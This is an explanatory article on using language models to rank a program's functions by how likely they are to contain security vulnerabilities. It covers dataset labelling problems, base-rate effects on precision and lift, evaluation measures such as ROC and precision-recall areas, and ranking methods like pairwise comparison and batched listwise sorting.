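# How precisely language models rank functions by likelihood of vulnerability

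## What it means to rank functions by likelihood of vulnerability

Ranking functions by likelihood of vulnerability means ordering the parts of a program so that those most likely to contain a security flaw come first. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security, which is close to the definition in *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. A large program has tens of thousands of functions and only a few contain a vulnerability, so anyone searching for vulnerabilities has to decide which functions to examine.

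Researchers first tried to guide that decision with software metrics, numbers that describe code or its history, such as length, branching, frequency of change or number of authors. Later they trained classifiers on past vulnerabilities. Recent work mostly uses large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies of such models published from January 2020 to June 2025, 106 of them in 2024.

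### A function and its flaw

A function is a named block of code that does one job. Other parts of the program call it, usually pass it data, and often get a result back. The C function below copies a name into a buffer, a fixed-size piece of memory. It follows an example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

```c
void store_name(char *name) {
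    char buf[24];         /* room for 24 bytes */
    strcpy(buf, name);    /* copies until the name ends */
    /* ... work with buf ... */
}
```

`strcpy` copies until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the name, without checking the size of the buffer. A 23-character name fits, with one byte left for the end marker, but a 200-character name runs past the end of `buf` and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who chooses the input carefully can often make it run their own code. Adding one line before the copy fixes the function: `if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;`.

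In MITRE's example, the flaw matters only if an attacker can influence the contents of `name`. If every caller passes a name from a fixed list of short ones, the missing check is careless but harmless. You can't tell which is the case by reading the function alone. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) give a real example of a function that divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. The function's callers may or may not check for zero first. They concluded that for more than 90% of functions in the most widely used research datasets, it is impossible to decide whether the function is vulnerable without seeing code outside it.

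Some flaws are even less visible in the code. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in libvirt, a program that manages virtual machines. The function sets how long libvirt waits for a reply from a virtual machine. Each of its lines is correct, but it lacks a check to reject callers with read-only access, so such a caller can set the waiting time to zero and disrupt the service. A human auditor notices the missing check by comparing the function with related functions that have it.

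Judging one function carefully can require reading a lot of other code, and some projects are very large. Version 7.2 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has more than 43 million lines, according to *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (Linux Pro Magazine, 2026). At a thousand lines an hour, one reviewer would need about twenty years of full-time work to read it once. An agent, meaning a language model that works in steps with tools such as reading files and running programs, reads far faster, but each function it studies costs money. Armillotta and colleagues say it is impractical to gather the surrounding evidence for every function in a repository (the full collection of a project's code). Human experts also read selectively. According to *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026), they start from a guess about the type of flaw, search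 for likely entry points, and follow the calls from there.

### Four questions that look alike

Researchers ask at least four different questions about vulnerabilities in code, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

Researchers most often test whether a method can tell if a function is vulnerable, a task they call detection. Risse and colleagues collected 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection from leading venues. In 88% of them, the method receives a single function and answers yes or no. Among the 227 language-model studies, Kaniewski and colleagues counted 156 that use a yes/no format, though not always on single functions.

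Ranking functions by likelihood of vulnerability means deciding which to study first. A ranking can be wrong about many individual functions and still save most of the work. For example, the system that Armillotta and colleagues built first discards functions that look irrelevant by keyword, then reduces each remaining function to its signature (its name, parameters and return type) and the names of the functions it calls. A language model reads this list and ranks the functions by their relevance to the type of flaw being sought. The model has not yet seen the inside of any function, so it cannot tell whether a check is missing, but the ranking is only used to decide where the more intensive analysis goes.

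After somebody reports a problem, others must find the code responsible. Vijay and colleagues test this on 500 tasks from 290 real repositories. The agent receives a general description of a type of weakness and must name the vulnerable files. It can search and read files but not change them. This task is close to ranking, but the agent has a large advantage over a reviewer who opens an unfamiliar codebase, because it is told what type of flaw to look for and normally has good reason to think the flaw is there.

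Unlike the other questions, "How severe is this flaw?" assumes that everyone already agrees the vulnerability exists. The usual answer is a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read the memory of web servers, has a score of 7.5. That score doesn't measure how likely any other function in OpenSSL is to be vulnerable.

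The word "prioritization" adds to the confusion. In the literature on severity, it means deciding which known vulnerabilities to repair first, but Armillotta and colleagues use it to mean deciding which unexamined functions to study first.

*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review, suggests that few researchers work on prediction under that name. It defines prediction as asking whether a component is likely to contain or develop vulnerabilities. Of the 23 studies it kept from 197 records, nine concern the assessment of known flaws and three are labelled "prediction". Those three are a security assessment of components of a Windows development kit, a method for ordering the alarms of static analysers (tools that search code for suspicious patterns without running it), and a repository of vulnerabilities and attacks on internet-connected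 devices. As the review describes them, none of the three ranks the functions of a program.

The figure needs some care because Ullah and colleagues excluded studies that only covered detection, even where sorting functions by the detector's output would give a ranking. They also lacked direct access to the six databases they had planned to search and used a substitute index instead, so they may have missed studies. Still, it seems that most of the evidence on ranking has to come from experiments designed to answer a different question.

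### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a tool flags 50 functions as suspicious. The numbers here are invented. A table that sets the tool's verdicts against the truth goes by the name of confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 42 | 948 | 990 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

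Suppose a tool checks 1,000 functions, 10 of which are vulnerable, and flags 50, including 8 of the vulnerable ones. Its precision, the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, is 8 of 50, or 16%. Its recall, the share of vulnerable functions that it flags, is 8 of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of sound functions that it flags, is 42 of 990, or about 4.2%.

Readers often confuse precision with the false positive rate because both get worse as false alarms increase. The false positive rate is the share of sound functions that a tool flags, while precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable. When only 1% of functions are vulnerable, 84% of a tool's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is just 4.2%. Accuracy is also misleading here, because this tool gives the right verdict on 95.6% of functions, while one that never flags anything would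 score 99%.

Precision is easier to judge against the base rate, which is the share of all functions under consideration that are vulnerable, here 1%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, here 16, so a function picked from the flagged group is sixteen times as likely to be vulnerable as one picked at random from all the functions. By this measure the tool performs rather well, even though 84% of the functions it flags are false alarms.

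*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) measures the reviewer's workload as overhead, the average number of findings a reviewer examines before confirming one known vulnerability. If each flagged function counts as one finding, the tool in the table has an overhead of a little over six.

### Verdicts, scores and rankings

A confusion matrix requires a yes-or-no verdict for each function. Many tools first give each function a score, which is higher for functions the tool rates as more likely to be vulnerable, and then flag every function that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, but adds false alarms. Sorting the functions by score ranks them.

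A ranking uses only the order of the scores. If a tool gives every function twice the probability it should, the probabilities are wrong but the ranking is unchanged. Ties are a bigger problem. A tool that answers only yes or no sorts the functions into two groups, and the order within each group is arbitrary.

The order of a ranking matters a great deal when an agent can study only a few functions. Suppose an agent can study ten functions from the program above. It takes the top ten as its shortlist, the part of a ranking that goes on to closer study. A natural measure is precision at k, the share of vulnerable functions among the k ranked highest. If the eight vulnerable functions that the tool flagged are in places 1 to 8, precision at 10 is 80%. If they are in places 43 to 50, it is zero. Both rankings produce the same confusion matrix when the tool flags its top fifty. A study that reports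 only precision and recall at a single threshold therefore doesn't show how many vulnerable functions the agent would find in its shortlist.

### Where the labels come from

All of these measures require knowing which functions are vulnerable. Nobody has a complete list for real software, so researchers build a partial one from vulnerability fixes.

Software projects record every change to their code as a commit, and a commit that repairs a vulnerability is called a fixing commit. *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (Le, Du and Babar, 2024) describes how dataset builders use these commits to label functions. They first collect fixing commits, either from public vulnerability databases that link to the repair or by searching commit messages for security keywords. They then take the code as it stood just before the repair and label every function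 that contains lines the commit changed as "vulnerable". For the "non-vulnerable" group, the builders of the Big-Vul dataset used the functions in the same files that the commit left unchanged, while the builders of the Devign dataset used functions from commits that fixed no vulnerability.

The procedure works well for Heartbleed. The April 2014 fix added a missing length check to the code that answers heartbeat messages, so the procedure would label the two functions that lacked the check as vulnerable.

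It often works less well, because programmers also change functions for other reasons while repairing a flaw. *DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced another of these datasets, distinguishes three kinds of wrong label: the flaw spreads over several functions, the function changed only to accommodate the repair (by gaining a parameter, for instance), or the function is unrelated to the flaw and the commit only tidied its spacing. Such errors are common. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) audited 35,849 "vulnerable" labels and could confirm 57.2% of them. PrimeVul, a newer dataset, uses stricter rules to address these errors. It accepts a label if the function is the only one the commit changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to that function.

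The "non-vulnerable" label has a deeper problem, since it means only that no fixing commit has touched that version of the function. The Heartbleed flaw entered OpenSSL's source code on 31 December 2011, and a dataset built from fixing commits in 2013 would have labelled both affected functions non-vulnerable. The flaw went unfixed for more than two years, which is not unusual. Le and colleagues cite earlier studies in which vulnerabilities stayed in the code for over 1,000 days on average before they were fixed. In the most striking case of their own, a function in the video software FFmpeg used a variable without first giving it a value, and the error went unfixed for 5,121 days. During that time, 258 other commits modified the function without changing the faulty line. Devign contains one of those intermediate versions, labelled "non-vulnerable".

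Testing cannot easily establish that a function is sound, either. A failed attempt to trigger a flaw may mean that the testers tried too few inputs or watched for the wrong symptom, so Zhang and Chen do not treat it as grounds for calling a function sound. Le and colleagues did not try to trace sound functions back through history, because it is extremely hard to guarantee that code contains no vulnerability.

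Labeling errors can make a published precision too low or too high. Some of the 42 false alarms in the table may be vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. If three of them were, the tool's true precision would be 22%, not the 16% calculated from the labels. Functions wrongly labeled "vulnerable" can inflate precision, because flagging them counts as correct. Determining the true precision requires verification, which means checking a suspected vulnerability by independent means, such as an input that crashes the program.

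## Why rare vulnerabilities make precision low

Even with perfect labels, a detector usually has low precision in a large program, because sound functions outnumber vulnerable ones by thousands to one. A detector that wrongly flags half a percent of the sound functions will raise far more false alarms than there are vulnerabilities.

If 20 of a program's 100,000 functions are vulnerable, the base rate is 0.02%. That rate is realistic, since *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models* (2024) gives a range of 0.008% to 0.18% for the repositories it covers.

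### The formula

Call the number of functions N, the base rate π, the recall R and the false positive rate F. The program has πN vulnerable functions and the detector flags a share R of them, so it scores πRN hits. It also flags a share F of the (1 − π)N sound functions, which adds (1 − π)FN false alarms. Precision is hits divided by all flags, and N cancels:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A strict detector and a loose one would both have low precision on the example program. The strict detector has a recall of 11.2% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly these rates for a small language model on the PrimeVul dataset. The strict detector finds about 2.2 of the 20 vulnerable functions on average and raises 500 false alarms, so its precision is 0.45%. The loose detector is an invented example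 with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 15%. It finds 16 vulnerable functions and raises 15,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.11%.

Better recall doesn't raise precision much. If the strict detector caught all 20 vulnerabilities with the same false positive rate, its precision would still be under 4%. A large gain requires a lower false positive rate. At 80% recall, a detector catches 16 vulnerabilities, so for half its flags to be right, it can raise only 16 false alarms among the 99,980 sound functions. That is a false positive rate of about 0.016%, and the loose detector's rate is more than 900 times higher.

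When vulnerabilities are rare and precision is low, the formula gets simpler. The factor 1 − π is almost 1, and the hits in the denominator are negligible next to the false alarms, which leaves:

precision ≈ π × R/F

Dividing precision by π gives the lift, which is roughly R/F, or about 22 for the strict detector and 5.3 for the loose one. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) has a more extreme example, a classifier with 10% precision where one case in 10,000 is positive, for a lift of 1,000.

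The approximation breaks down once hits make up a good part of the flags. At 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.016%, R/F is 5,000, but precision is 50% and the true lift is 2,500. The version that always holds uses odds, meaning hits per false alarm:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × R/F

Lift is also exactly equal to recall divided by the share of all functions that the detector flags, so it can be calculated without knowing precision. *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models* reports no precision, because nobody knows how many undiscovered vulnerabilities its repositories contain. It does report recall on the known vulnerabilities and the share of functions flagged. Dividing the first by the second gives the lift, provided that the known vulnerabilities are about as easy to flag as the unknown ones.

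Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that monitors a computer's logs for attacks. In the paper's example, a site produces a million log records a day, 20 of which contain traces of two attacks. Even a detector that catches every trace needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of the traces at that rate lowers precision to 58%. Catching every trace with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do. Progress since then has been slow. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put the false positive rate of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

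### Precision belongs to a dataset as well as a detector

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 sound ones, a base rate of 2.7%. On this set, the strict detector correctly flags about 78 functions and wrongly flags about 126, so its precision is 38%. The same detector's precision is only 0.45% in the example program, where vulnerabilities are rarer. Someone who expected the 38% figure to hold there would overestimate precision by a factor of 85.

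Lift varies less than precision between programs, but it is still about 14 on PrimeVul and 22 in the example program. It is lower on PrimeVul because, at the higher base rate there, hits are no longer a negligible share of the flagged functions. R/F is the same in both, so it is safer to take R/F from a benchmark and calculate a new program's precision using the odds formula and that program's base rate.

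Even that assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same, and they may not. Ding and colleagues took their non-vulnerable functions from commits that fixed vulnerabilities, using both the fixed versions and the functions those commits left unchanged. Functions in the rest of a large program could be easier or harder than these to identify as non-vulnerable.

The base rate can also vary a lot within one product. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counted flaws that Microsoft later fixed in twelve parts of the Windows kernel. A driver that handles network sockets had 23 in 1,265 functions, while the central kernel file had 20 in 34,984. If each flaw sits in its own function, the strict detector would have a precision of about 29% on the driver and 1.3% on the kernel file, so the choice of which code to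 scan can affect precision more than the choice of detector.

### What a fixed budget buys

Axelsson's security officer has to deal with alarms as they arrive, and probably stops believing them when half are false. Someone searching a codebase is better off because they can check the most suspicious functions first and stop when their budget runs out.

Suppose an agent can inspect k functions, each inspection costs c, and an inspection always recognises a vulnerability. If precision at k is p, then:

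- the expected number of hits is k × p
- the chance of at least one hit is about 1 − (1 − p)^k
- the expected cost per confirmed vulnerability is c / p

The table applies this to the example program, with 100 inspections at an invented price of $10 each. For both detectors, the agent picks at random from the flagged functions.

| | Precision | Lift | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit | Cost per vulnerability |
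|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.02% | 1 | 0.02 | 2% | $50,000 |
| Loose detector | 0.11% | 5.3 | 0.11 | 10% | $9,400 |
| Strict detector | 0.45% | 22 | 0.45 | 36% | $2,200 |

Even when more than 99% of the functions on a shortlist are not vulnerable, the shortlist raises the agent's chance of finding a vulnerability from 2% to 36%. The agent will still most likely find none.

Which detector is better depends on the budget. The strict detector looks better in every column, but its list runs out after 502 inspections, which cost about $5,000 and find two vulnerabilities. Picking at random from the remaining functions would then cost $56,000 for each further vulnerability. Inspecting the loose detector's whole list would cost about $150,000 and find 16.

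If the detector gives scores, picking at random from the flagged functions also wastes information, because the highest-scoring functions may be much more likely to be vulnerable than the rest. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, tested a small model that scores C and C++ functions. With a fixed threshold, it had a recall of 15% at a false positive rate of 6%, a lift of about 2.5. They also used it to rank candidates at a simulated base rate of 1 in 200. The first 25 candidates then contained an average of 2.3 real findings, compared with 0.125 in random order, which is a precision of 9.2% and a lift of 18. The two results come from different sets of functions, and the second is probably too high, because the same model had earlier been used to choose which candidates people read and labelled.

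A second test by De Wachter and colleagues avoids that bias, and its lift is much smaller. They took 75 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and measured how often the function that developers later fixed ranked near the top of its repository's queue. Only 18 of the 75 survived the earlier filters and were ranked. The model put 16 of them in the top 25, against 11 expected from random order, a lift of 1.4. A perfect ranking would have put all 18 there, a lift of only 1.6, because the queues were short, with a median of 60 functions. Lift always has a ceiling like this, so a lift measured on short queues is weak evidence of how well the same model would rank 100,000 functions.

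### When a cheap ranking is worth having

Scoring every function costs money too. An agent choosing functions at random would need L times as many inspections to match a shortlist with lift L, so the shortlist saves (L − 1) × k × c in inspection costs. The ranking beats random choice if scoring the whole program costs less than that. With the strict detector and 100 inspections at $10 each, the saving is about $21,000, so scoring 100,000 functions is worthwhile at up to about 21 cents each.

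Small models easily fit within that limit. De Wachter and colleagues' model made 4.4 decisions per second on one desktop machine with a list price of $4,000 to $7,000. At two questions per function, it would take about 13 hours to process the example program.

A ranking can beat random choice and still cost too much, however, because random choice costs $50,000 per vulnerability. For comparison, De Wachter and colleagues cite an OpenAI run that found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel for about $1,280 each. The strict shortlist would match that price if an inspection cost less than $5.70. Kim and colleagues' agents found more than 200 vulnerabilities in Windows for $53,500 in model usage, or under $270 each, which the strict shortlist would match only at about $1.20 per inspection. These comparisons are rough because the projects searched different software and OpenAI's price includes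 developing working attacks.

*Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (2018) names two ways to lower the cost per vulnerability, c / p: raising precision, and reducing the cost of each false alarm, for instance by pointing reviewers to a function instead of a whole file. With agents, the second way may be easier. Halving the cost of an inspection lowers the cost per vulnerability as much as doubling precision does.

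An agent also makes mistakes when it inspects functions. If it recognises only half of the vulnerable functions it studies, it needs twice as many inspections for each vulnerability it finds. If it also raises false alarms, the formula applies again, with the precision of the shortlist as the new base rate. For example, if the agent's check has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, its precision would be 1.6% on all 100,000 functions but 26% on the strict detector's shortlist, as long as the check doesn't tend to make mistakes on the same functions as the detector. The best argument for a ranking with low precision is that it gives the next step, which takes more work per function, a much higher base rate.

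A good result at a late step can also be misleading. When reviewers read at most two findings per function, the best system in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* had a recall of 68% and an overhead of 2.9. Overhead is the number of findings a reviewer examines per confirmed vulnerability. But that test had 50 known vulnerabilities in about 50 functions. The example program has 4,999 sound functions for every vulnerable one, so the reviewer would also have to examine whatever the system reported about the sound functions.

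### Accuracy, F1 and the area under the ROC curve

Most papers on vulnerability detection summarise a detector in a single number, and the popular choices all go wrong when vulnerabilities are rare.

Accuracy is the worst of these measures because a tool can score highly by flagging nothing. On the example program, such a tool scores 99.98%, ahead of the strict detector at 99.5% and the loose one at 85%. On PrimeVul's test set, flagging nothing gives an accuracy of 97.3%. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five models on PrimeVul in the standard way, and all five scored slightly lower, between 96.65% and 97.02%.

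F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are high. Because it depends on precision, it also depends on the base rate. The strict detector has an F1 of 17% on PrimeVul and 0.9% in the example program. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and sound functions, a tool that flags everything has an F1 of 67%. Ding and colleagues object that F1 combines misses and false alarms into one penalty, although false alarms are the main difficulty in practice. One of their models had a respectable F1 of 63% on BigVul but missed 82% of the vulnerable functions when they capped its false positive rate at 0.5%.

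The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The area doesn't depend on what share of functions are vulnerable, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors across datasets. But as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out, you can't work out precision from the curve unless you know that share.

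Even when the area under the ROC curve is high, a reviewer may still have to read many sound functions before reaching a vulnerable one. With an area of 0.99, an average of 1% of the sound functions rank ahead of each vulnerable function, which is 1,000 functions in the example program. With the area of 0.73 that De Wachter and colleagues measured for their model, the average is 27,000.

The area also averages over the whole ranking, while an agent inspects only the top. Suppose one ranking puts ten of the 20 vulnerable functions in the first ten places and scatters the rest at random. Another puts all 20 together, about a quarter of the way down. Both rankings have an area of 0.75, but an agent that can inspect ten functions finds ten vulnerabilities with the first and none with the second.

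*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable. Of the 49 authors who answered a survey about the results, 77% agreed that security papers frequently ignore the base rate. Its recommendations include precision-recall curves, which plot precision against recall at every threshold, and measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a tolerable false positive rate.

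*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that the area under the precision-recall curve is not always the better measure when positives are rare, although many researchers hold that it is. When a sound function is ranked just above a vulnerable one, swapping them raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more the closer they are to the top. The choice of measure should therefore depend on the use, not on rarity alone. If a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the mistakes at the bottom of the ranking matter most.

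McDermott and colleagues' argument supports using the precision-recall area here, because a shortlist depends on the top of the ranking. But they also showed that this measure can favour improvements in groups where positives are common. In a codebase, a model's score might therefore rise as it gets better at finding frequent types of flaw, even if it ignores rare ones. The area is also hard to estimate from few positives, as *Resolving power* (2023) notes, and a program with 20 known vulnerabilities has very few.

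Limiting the false positive rate, as Ding and colleagues do, is a sensible compromise, but the limit should match the number of functions that can be inspected. Their limit of 0.5% allows 500 false alarms in the example program. For an agent that can inspect only 100 functions, the relevant results are those at false positive rates below 0.1%.

### Measures that count the reading

The discussion so far has treated every function as equal work to inspect, though one may have five lines and another five hundred. Researchers who predict ordinary software defects have developed "effort-aware" measures that account for this difference. The most common is recall at 20% of lines, which is the share of all defects found in the first fifth of the code when it is read in ranked order. A random order scores about 20%, as *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers*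 (2023) notes, so only the excess over that reflects the quality of the ranking.

A fifth of the code is far too much to review in a big project. In version 7.2 of the Linux kernel, it would be more than eight million lines. Le and colleagues also report the share of vulnerable lines in the top 1% of lines, which is closer to the amount anyone could review.

Measuring effort in lines can also favour rankings that give reviewers more changes to inspect and more false alarms. In earlier work, sorting code changes by the size of the file they touched, smallest first, had found more defective changes within 20% of the lines than a model trained on past defects. Huang, Xia and Lo (2018) showed in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* that reviewers who followed this order had to inspect two to three times as many changes for the same number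 of lines, so they found more defects but also met more false alarms at the top of the list. Huang and colleagues also took the changes that a classifier had flagged and sorted them by predicted risk divided by size. Average recall was 47% to 108% higher than the original trained model's, with about as many changes to inspect.

An agent studying functions has a similar problem, since even a five-line function can require reading its callers. A more realistic model of inspection effort is a fixed amount per function plus an amount for each line. To find as many vulnerable functions as possible with a given effort, the agent should sort functions by the probability that they are vulnerable divided by the effort of inspecting them. Precision at k is the right measure when the fixed amount dominates, and recall at a given share of lines is the right measure when the per-line amount dominates.

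Huang and colleagues also count initial false alarms, the number of items a reviewer checks before finding the first real defect, because developers tend to give up on a tool whose first few suggestions are all wrong. With two hits placed at random among the strict detector's 502 flags, a reviewer would check about 167 false alarms on average before the first hit. An agent can keep going, but at $10 an inspection it will have spent $1,670 by then. The count depends on the position of a single function, so it can vary widely between programs, and an average over many programs is much more informative than one good result.

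## How a language model's output becomes a ranking

The arithmetic so far has assumed that a detector gives each function a score. A language model instead produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token from a list of probabilities. Researchers have several ways to turn the text or the probabilities into a ranking, and these need very different numbers of model calls. The table uses the example program with 100,000 functions and assumes 30 lines per function.

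| Method | What goes into one call | What comes out | Calls for the whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | One function | A probability | 100,000 |
| "Yes" against "no" | One function and a question | The probabilities of two words | 100,000 |
| Stated rating | One function and a scale | A number, such as 4 | 100,000 |
| Pairwise comparison | Two functions | The more suspicious one | 5 billion for all pairs, 1.7 million with a sorting algorithm |
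| Listwise ranking | A batch of ten functions | The batch in order | 10,000 per pass, with several passes |
| Anomaly score | Code with one line removed | A guess at the missing line | 3 million |

### Scoring one function at a time

To make a classifier, researchers take a model already trained on a lot of code and fine-tune it, which means training it further on functions labelled vulnerable or not vulnerable. The classifier outputs the probability that each function is vulnerable, and it takes little compute to run because it generates no text.

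Small classifiers often can't process a whole function. CodeBERT, a popular base model, accepts 512 tokens, and LineVul, a detector built on it, drops the rest. Wang, Liu and colleagues calculated in *ANVIL* that this left LineVul with an average of 25 lines per function in their test, out of an average of 141. A flaw on line 60 would usually not affect the score.

A classifier can also give every function the same label. In *ObliVul* (2026), a fine-tuned CodeBERT flagged every function as vulnerable in a test of 422 pairs from PrimeVul, where each pair contains the vulnerable and repaired versions of one function. Those labels can't rank the functions, although the probabilities behind them might. Numerical scores can tie too. The paper's own detector gave the vulnerable version a higher score in 274 pairs, a lower one in 71 and exactly the same one in 77.

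The second method needs no extra training. The researcher asks a general model whether a function contains a vulnerability and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". This gives a fine-grained score even if the model would answer "yes" every time. However, some providers don't reveal these probabilities.

The results so far are poor. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compared several scores for six fairly small open models on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The yes/no probability was higher for the vulnerable version in 45% to 55% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' written verdicts did about as well, at 50% to 57% with ties counted as half. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, got 81% to 82%. The models seem to hold useful information that their answers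 don't reflect, though some of the probe's success may come from differences in length between the two versions. The test is also harder than making a shortlist, which only requires vulnerable functions to score above unrelated functions that aren't vulnerable.

The third method is to ask the model for a rating, such as 1 to 5, as Anthropic did with files in its bug-finding work. This can be done with any model, but Gross (2025), in *Sift or Get Off the PoC*, tried scoring functions this way and gave up. Models struggled to score consistently even with a clear rubric, and a single number lost too much detail about the function. In an earlier post for the security company Bishop Fox, Gross wrote that models inflate their scores towards the top of the scale.

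Inflated ratings cause large ties. Suppose a model gives a rating of 5 to 2% of the example program's functions, including all 20 vulnerable ones. The lift is 50, which is excellent, but 2,000 functions tie for first place. An agent that can inspect only 100 of them has to choose at random and will find one vulnerable function on average.

The researcher can break ties by asking the model for each rating several times and averaging the answers, which multiplies the compute needed. Another way is to weight each possible rating by its probability, so that a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 becomes 4.4. This again requires access to the probabilities.

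### Comparing two functions

A model can compare two functions and choose the one more likely to be vulnerable, instead of rating each separately. The simplest way to turn these choices into a ranking is to compare every pair and order the functions by how often each is chosen. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n functions.

Here is an invented example with ten functions, two of them vulnerable. The ratings take ten calls and the comparisons take 45.

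| Function | Rating | Wins | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_packet` | 5 | 7 | No |
| `copy_name` | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| `parse_date` | 4 | 5 | No |
| `decode_image` | 4 | 6 | No |
| `resize_buffer` | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| `check_login` | 3 | 4 | No |
| `open_log` | 3 | 3 | No |
| `format_title` | 2 | 2 | No |
| `count_items` | 1 | 1 | No |
| `get_version` | 1 | 0 | No |

Suppose an agent can inspect three functions. If it chooses by rating, it takes `read_packet` and two of the four functions rated 4. If it picks those two at random, it finds one vulnerability on average and has a one in six chance of finding both. If it chooses by wins, it takes `copy_name`, `resize_buffer` and `read_packet`, which include both vulnerable functions. The area under the ROC curve is 0.75 for the ratings and 1 for the wins, counting a tie as half, as De Wachter and colleagues do.

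Pairwise comparison does better in this example because the invented comparisons are all correct. A model that can't tell which of two functions is vulnerable will produce a detailed ranking that is no more useful than the ties. Its answers can also form a loop, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the functions may then tie on wins as well.

The main problem with comparing every pair is the number of model calls, since 100,000 functions would need five billion. A standard sorting algorithm that uses the model as its comparator needs far fewer, roughly n log₂ n, but each answer then affects the ranking more. Gross points out that in one such method, a single wrong answer can permanently remove a relevant item from the top of the list.

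Comparisons also measure only relative likelihood. The model has to pick one function as more likely to be vulnerable even when both are sound, so a function can win every comparison in a program without vulnerabilities. An agent can use the order to decide which function to check first, but it needs another way to decide when to stop.

### Ranking in batches

Listwise ranking gives the model many functions at once and asks for them in order. With long lists, models leave items out, repeat them or refuse the task. Gross's solution was to use small batches, first in a tool called raink and then in a more developed version called SiftRank, which works as follows:

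1. Shuffle the functions and divide them into batches of about ten.
2. Have the model order each batch, and record each function's place in its batch.
3. Shuffle again and repeat, averaging each function's places.
4. Sort by average place and find the point where the averages start to rise sharply. Stop repeating when this point has stayed the same for five passes, or after 50 passes.
5. Keep the functions above that point and start again with only those, until one function is left or the order stops changing.

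Shuffling matters because a function's rank depends on the other functions in its batch. In the example program, nearly every batch contains no vulnerable function, so a non-vulnerable one ranks first. Over several passes, a suspicious function should stay near the top while the others change position. However, a function that falls below the cutoff can never return to the top group.

Gross tested SiftRank on a security update for SonicWall firewalls that changed 2,197 functions. One of the changes fixed a flaw that let attackers log in without a password, but the public advisory described the flaw only in general terms. A model first summarised each function in a few sentences. SiftRank then ranked 2,713 items, each a single function or a function together with one it calls, by relevance to the advisory. Using a small, cheap model, gpt-5-nano, and batches of five, it made 7,622 calls, took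 99 seconds and cost $0.82. Comparing every pair would have taken 3.7 million calls. The vulnerable function was in the fourth-ranked item. Gross also grouped high-ranking functions that call each other, and the top-ranked of the 119 groups contained five functions, including the vulnerable one.

With the summaries, the whole job cost $1.47. At the same rate, ranking the example program would cost about $67, far below the $21,000 that the strict detector's shortlist saved in inspections.

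It is much less clear how well this would work on a program with no advisory. Here the model had been told that the flaw involved authentication and session cookies, and that one of the changed functions fixed it. The summaries probably helped it find functions related to those topics more than they helped it identify the flaw, much as Antaeus ranks functions from their signatures and the functions they call. Gross reports finding unknown vulnerabilities by asking which functions most likely contain an authentication bypass, but gives no success rate. Results vary even with an advisory. Bishop Fox reports that in five runs on one patch, raink ranked the right function first three times, and that function's average position was within the top 7%.

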